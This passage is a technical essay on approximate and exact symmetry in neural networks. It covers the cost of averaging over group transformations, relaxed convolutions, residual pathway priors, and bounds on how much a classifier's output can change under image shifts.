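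The bound does not quite establish the rule about matching. It is an upper limit on the error, so the λ that minimises it may not minimise the error itself. More importantly, C does not measure how asymmetric the data are. An intermediate step in the proof compares the right outputs for an image and its transformed copies, so the approximation error there is zero when the labels are exactly symmetric. But the final formula replaces this comparison with a general limit on how fast the right output can change between any two images. C therefore stays above zero even for perfectly symmetric labels, and with enough examples the formula still has its minimum below full symmetry.

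The bound also doesn't give much support to a tolerance as such. If λ is fixed and a stands for Cλ^(1/d), the terms containing ε are 2ε + (a − ε)₊². For a = 0.5, they add up to 0.25 when ε is zero and 0.36 when ε is 0.1, and for any a up to 1 they are smallest when ε is zero. A tolerance can help only by allowing more shifts to count towards λ. Petrache and Trivedi set ε to zero before looking for the optimum, so their result is mainly an argument for partial invariance.

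Measurements on photographs don't show much harm from excess symmetry either. In Michaeli and colleagues' comparison, making ConvNeXt exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts did not lower its ImageNet accuracy.

### The cost of exactness

Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, compare the cost of the two goals when the only tool is averaging. They take a model f, evaluate it on transformed copies of the input and combine the results with fixed weights ω(g) that add up to 1:

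f̄(x) = Σ ω(g) · f(g⁻¹·x), summed over all g in G.

The cost is the number of weights that are not zero, which is the number of times the model has to run.

Making a model exactly symmetric can require evaluating it on every transformation of the input. Suppose a model returns the brightness of the top left pixel. A weighted average of its outputs over all cyclic shifts is a weighted sum of all the pixels, with one weight for each shift. This sum is invariant only if all the weights are equal, so a 224-by-224 image needs all 50,176 evaluations. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that, for any finite group, the number of evaluations needed equals the size of the group under two conditions. Every transformation except the one that does nothing must change some function in the class, and the class must also contain products of sufficiently many of its functions. Simpler classes can need fewer evaluations,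 and a class of constant functions needs only one.

For approximate symmetry, they choose transformations at random and give them equal weight. Their ε is a ratio, unlike the ε in the earlier definitions. It compares the mean-square difference between the outputs for an image and its shifted copy after averaging with the same quantity before. With ε = 0.01, the typical difference falls to a tenth of what it was. For any ε below 1, the following number of random transformations is enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every function in the class at once:

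2.67 × (ln |G| + ln(1/δ) + 0.7) / ε, rounded up.

The natural logarithm of 50,176 is about 10.8. With δ = 1%, the formula gives:

| ε | Evaluations, difference averaged over shifts | Evaluations, same limit for each shift separately | Exact symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 431 | 1,723 | 50,176 |
| 0.01 | 4,307 | 17,226 | 50,176 |
| 0.001 | 43,063 | 172,252 | 50,176 |

In general, the number of transformations to average over is a constant times ln |G| / ε, where the constant is at most 8/3 for the averaged version and 32/3 for the stricter one. The result holds for any finite-dimensional class of functions and needs neither of the conditions for the exact case. But at ε = 0.001 the reduction has nearly gone, and under the stricter version, averaging over all the shifts takes fewer transformations. The advantage is much larger for huge groups. In Tahmasebi and Weber's experiment, the transformations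 flip the signs of 20 numbers in any combination, which gives 1,048,576 transformations. Averaging over 32 of them, chosen at random, achieved most of the available reduction in test error.

The logarithm appears because the bound covers every function at once. For one given model, averaging over m random shifts reduces the mean-square variation to 1/m of its original value on average, however large the group, so a hundred shifts would be enough for ε = 0.01.

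Much of this comparison is irrelevant to shifts when the model is convolutional. The theorem concerns the number of runs needed for a black-box model, but a convolutional network with circular padding, no subsampling and global average pooling is exactly invariant in a single run. Even a network that halves its maps five times is invariant to cyclic shifts by multiples of 32 pixels if it has circular padding and global pooling, so exact averaging needs only 32 × 32 = 1,024 runs. Choosing the subsampling grid based on content removes the need for averaging and adds little training time. Exact invariance takes a lot of computation only when it must cover shifts by a fraction of a pixel, as in alias-free networks.

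The guarantee also allows rare large failures, because it limits only the mean-square difference between scores. Take the 50,176 cyclic shifts of one photograph, and suppose a classifier's score for "cat" is 0 at 25 of them and 1 at all the others. Two randomly chosen positions give different scores about 0.1% of the time, so the mean-square difference is only 0.001. No single shift gives a higher mean-square difference, so the stricter version of the guarantee doesn't help. Yet someone who can choose the shift can always change the answer, so worst-case robustness is zero.

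Tahmasebi and Weber also consider worst-case error. If the guarantee has to cover every function whose output changes at a limited rate, the number of evaluations is in general proportional to the size of the group again, so the exponential advantage disappears. They defend mean-square error on the grounds that theories of generalisation nearly always use it. That defence is fair when the goal is average accuracy, but not when someone is trying to fool a face scanner.

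### How to build approximate symmetry

Averaging works on a finished model. Other methods relax the symmetry inside the network, and one of them changes convolution itself. Elsayed and colleagues (2020) let the filter vary with location, and Wang and colleagues extended the idea to rotations and changes of scale in their work on fluids. For a row of numbers, the relaxed layer computes

(Lx)(n) = σ( b + Σᵤ Σₗ aₗ(n + u) · wₗ(u) · x(n + u) ).

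The layer has a few shared filters w₁, w₂ and so on, and the filter at each location is a mix of them in that location's own proportions aₗ. If the proportions are the same everywhere, the layer is an ordinary convolution. Three filters gave the best predictions in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Mixing a few shared filters in different proportions at each location takes far fewer weights than using a separate filter at every location. For a 224-by-224 map with 64 input and 64 output channels, separate three-by-three filters would need about 1.85 billion weights, while three shared filters and their proportions would need 261,120.

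Wang and colleagues report that Elsayed and colleagues found that relaxing weight sharing can improve image classification. Wang and colleagues' own relaxed networks predicted both simulated smoke and measured jet flows better than strictly equivariant networks and networks with no built-in symmetry. Fluids are a favourable case for this approach because outside forces and boundaries disturb a symmetry that the underlying equations have.

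If no proportion aₗ in such a layer differs by more than η between any two locations, the layer's equivariance error under a cyclic shift is at most η times the largest absolute input value times the sum of the absolute filter weights. With η = 0.01, inputs of absolute value up to 1 and absolute filter weights summing to 6, the bound is 0.06. Wang and colleagues penalize variation in the proportions during training, but they note that the strength of the penalty does not directly control how equivariant the model becomes, so η must still be measured afterwards.

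Finzi and colleagues (2021) put an unconstrained path beside an equivariant one in *Residual Pathway Priors*. In its simplest form the output is

f(x) = A(x) + B(x),

where A is exactly symmetric and B can be anything. A prior, meaning a preference that enough data can override, takes the place of the hard constraint, and B accounts for whatever A cannot explain. If A is invariant and B never exceeds β in size, the output changes by at most 2β under any transformation. The design also keeps the asymmetry in one place, where an engineer can examine it. Petrache and Trivedi report that soft constraints of this kind gave good results for agents that learn to move around by trial and error.

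Romero and Lohit (2022), in *Learning Partial Equivariances from Data*, let training decide which transformations to respect. A simplified version for invariance is

f(x) = Σ p(g) · h(g·x), summed over all g in G,

where h is an ordinary network and p is a learned set of probabilities. If p puts all its weight on the transformation that does nothing, f has no built-in symmetry. If p is spread evenly over the group, f is exactly invariant. For handwritten digits, a suitable p covers moderate rotations and stops well before a 6 becomes a 9. Petrache and Trivedi count this work among the evidence that strict equivariance can harm performance when it doesn't fit the task.

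### A tolerance needs a number and a place

The case for exact layers is strong for shifts of photographs. A network that is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts can still respond when a crop shift changes the content at the border. It can therefore already make the changes that the labels require, and any change in its output comes from the new border content. Relaxing the layers as well adds a second, unnecessary source of change. A well-chosen way of handling borders, such as full convolution, can reduce some of the remaining change. The argument is weaker for rotations of objects with a natural upright position, or for fluids in an uneven container, where the asymmetry affects the whole input.

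They can also object that "approximate" describes faulty networks as well as good ones. Many people would call an ordinary ResNet50 approximately invariant, and would say the same of the detector that missed a traffic light in one band of the frame. A claim of approximate invariance is informative only if it specifies which shifts it covers, how much the output can change, whether that limit is an average or a worst case, and where in the frame the largest changes occur.

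Approximate invariance can be guaranteed even for crop shifts. A photograph 224 pixels wide contains 25 crops of width 200, spaced one pixel apart, and any classifier's probabilities can be averaged over them. If the camera's view moves sideways by one pixel, 24 of those crops remain exactly the same and one is replaced, so no averaged probability can change by more than 1/25, or 0.04. A label that leads its nearest rival by more than 0.08 therefore cannot change. This limit holds for every photograph and every classifier, without circular padding or any assumption about symmetry.

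The limit on how much a probability can change grows by 0.04 with each further pixel and no longer restricts the change beyond 24 pixels, so the classifier can stop predicting "cat" once the cat has left the frame. Covering vertical shifts as well takes 625 crops, and a diagonal shift by one pixel can then change a probability by up to 0.078. Averaging also doesn't make the classifier correct. If it fails on small subjects near the edge, the averaged version can fail there too, although its probabilities change more gradually as the subject shifts.
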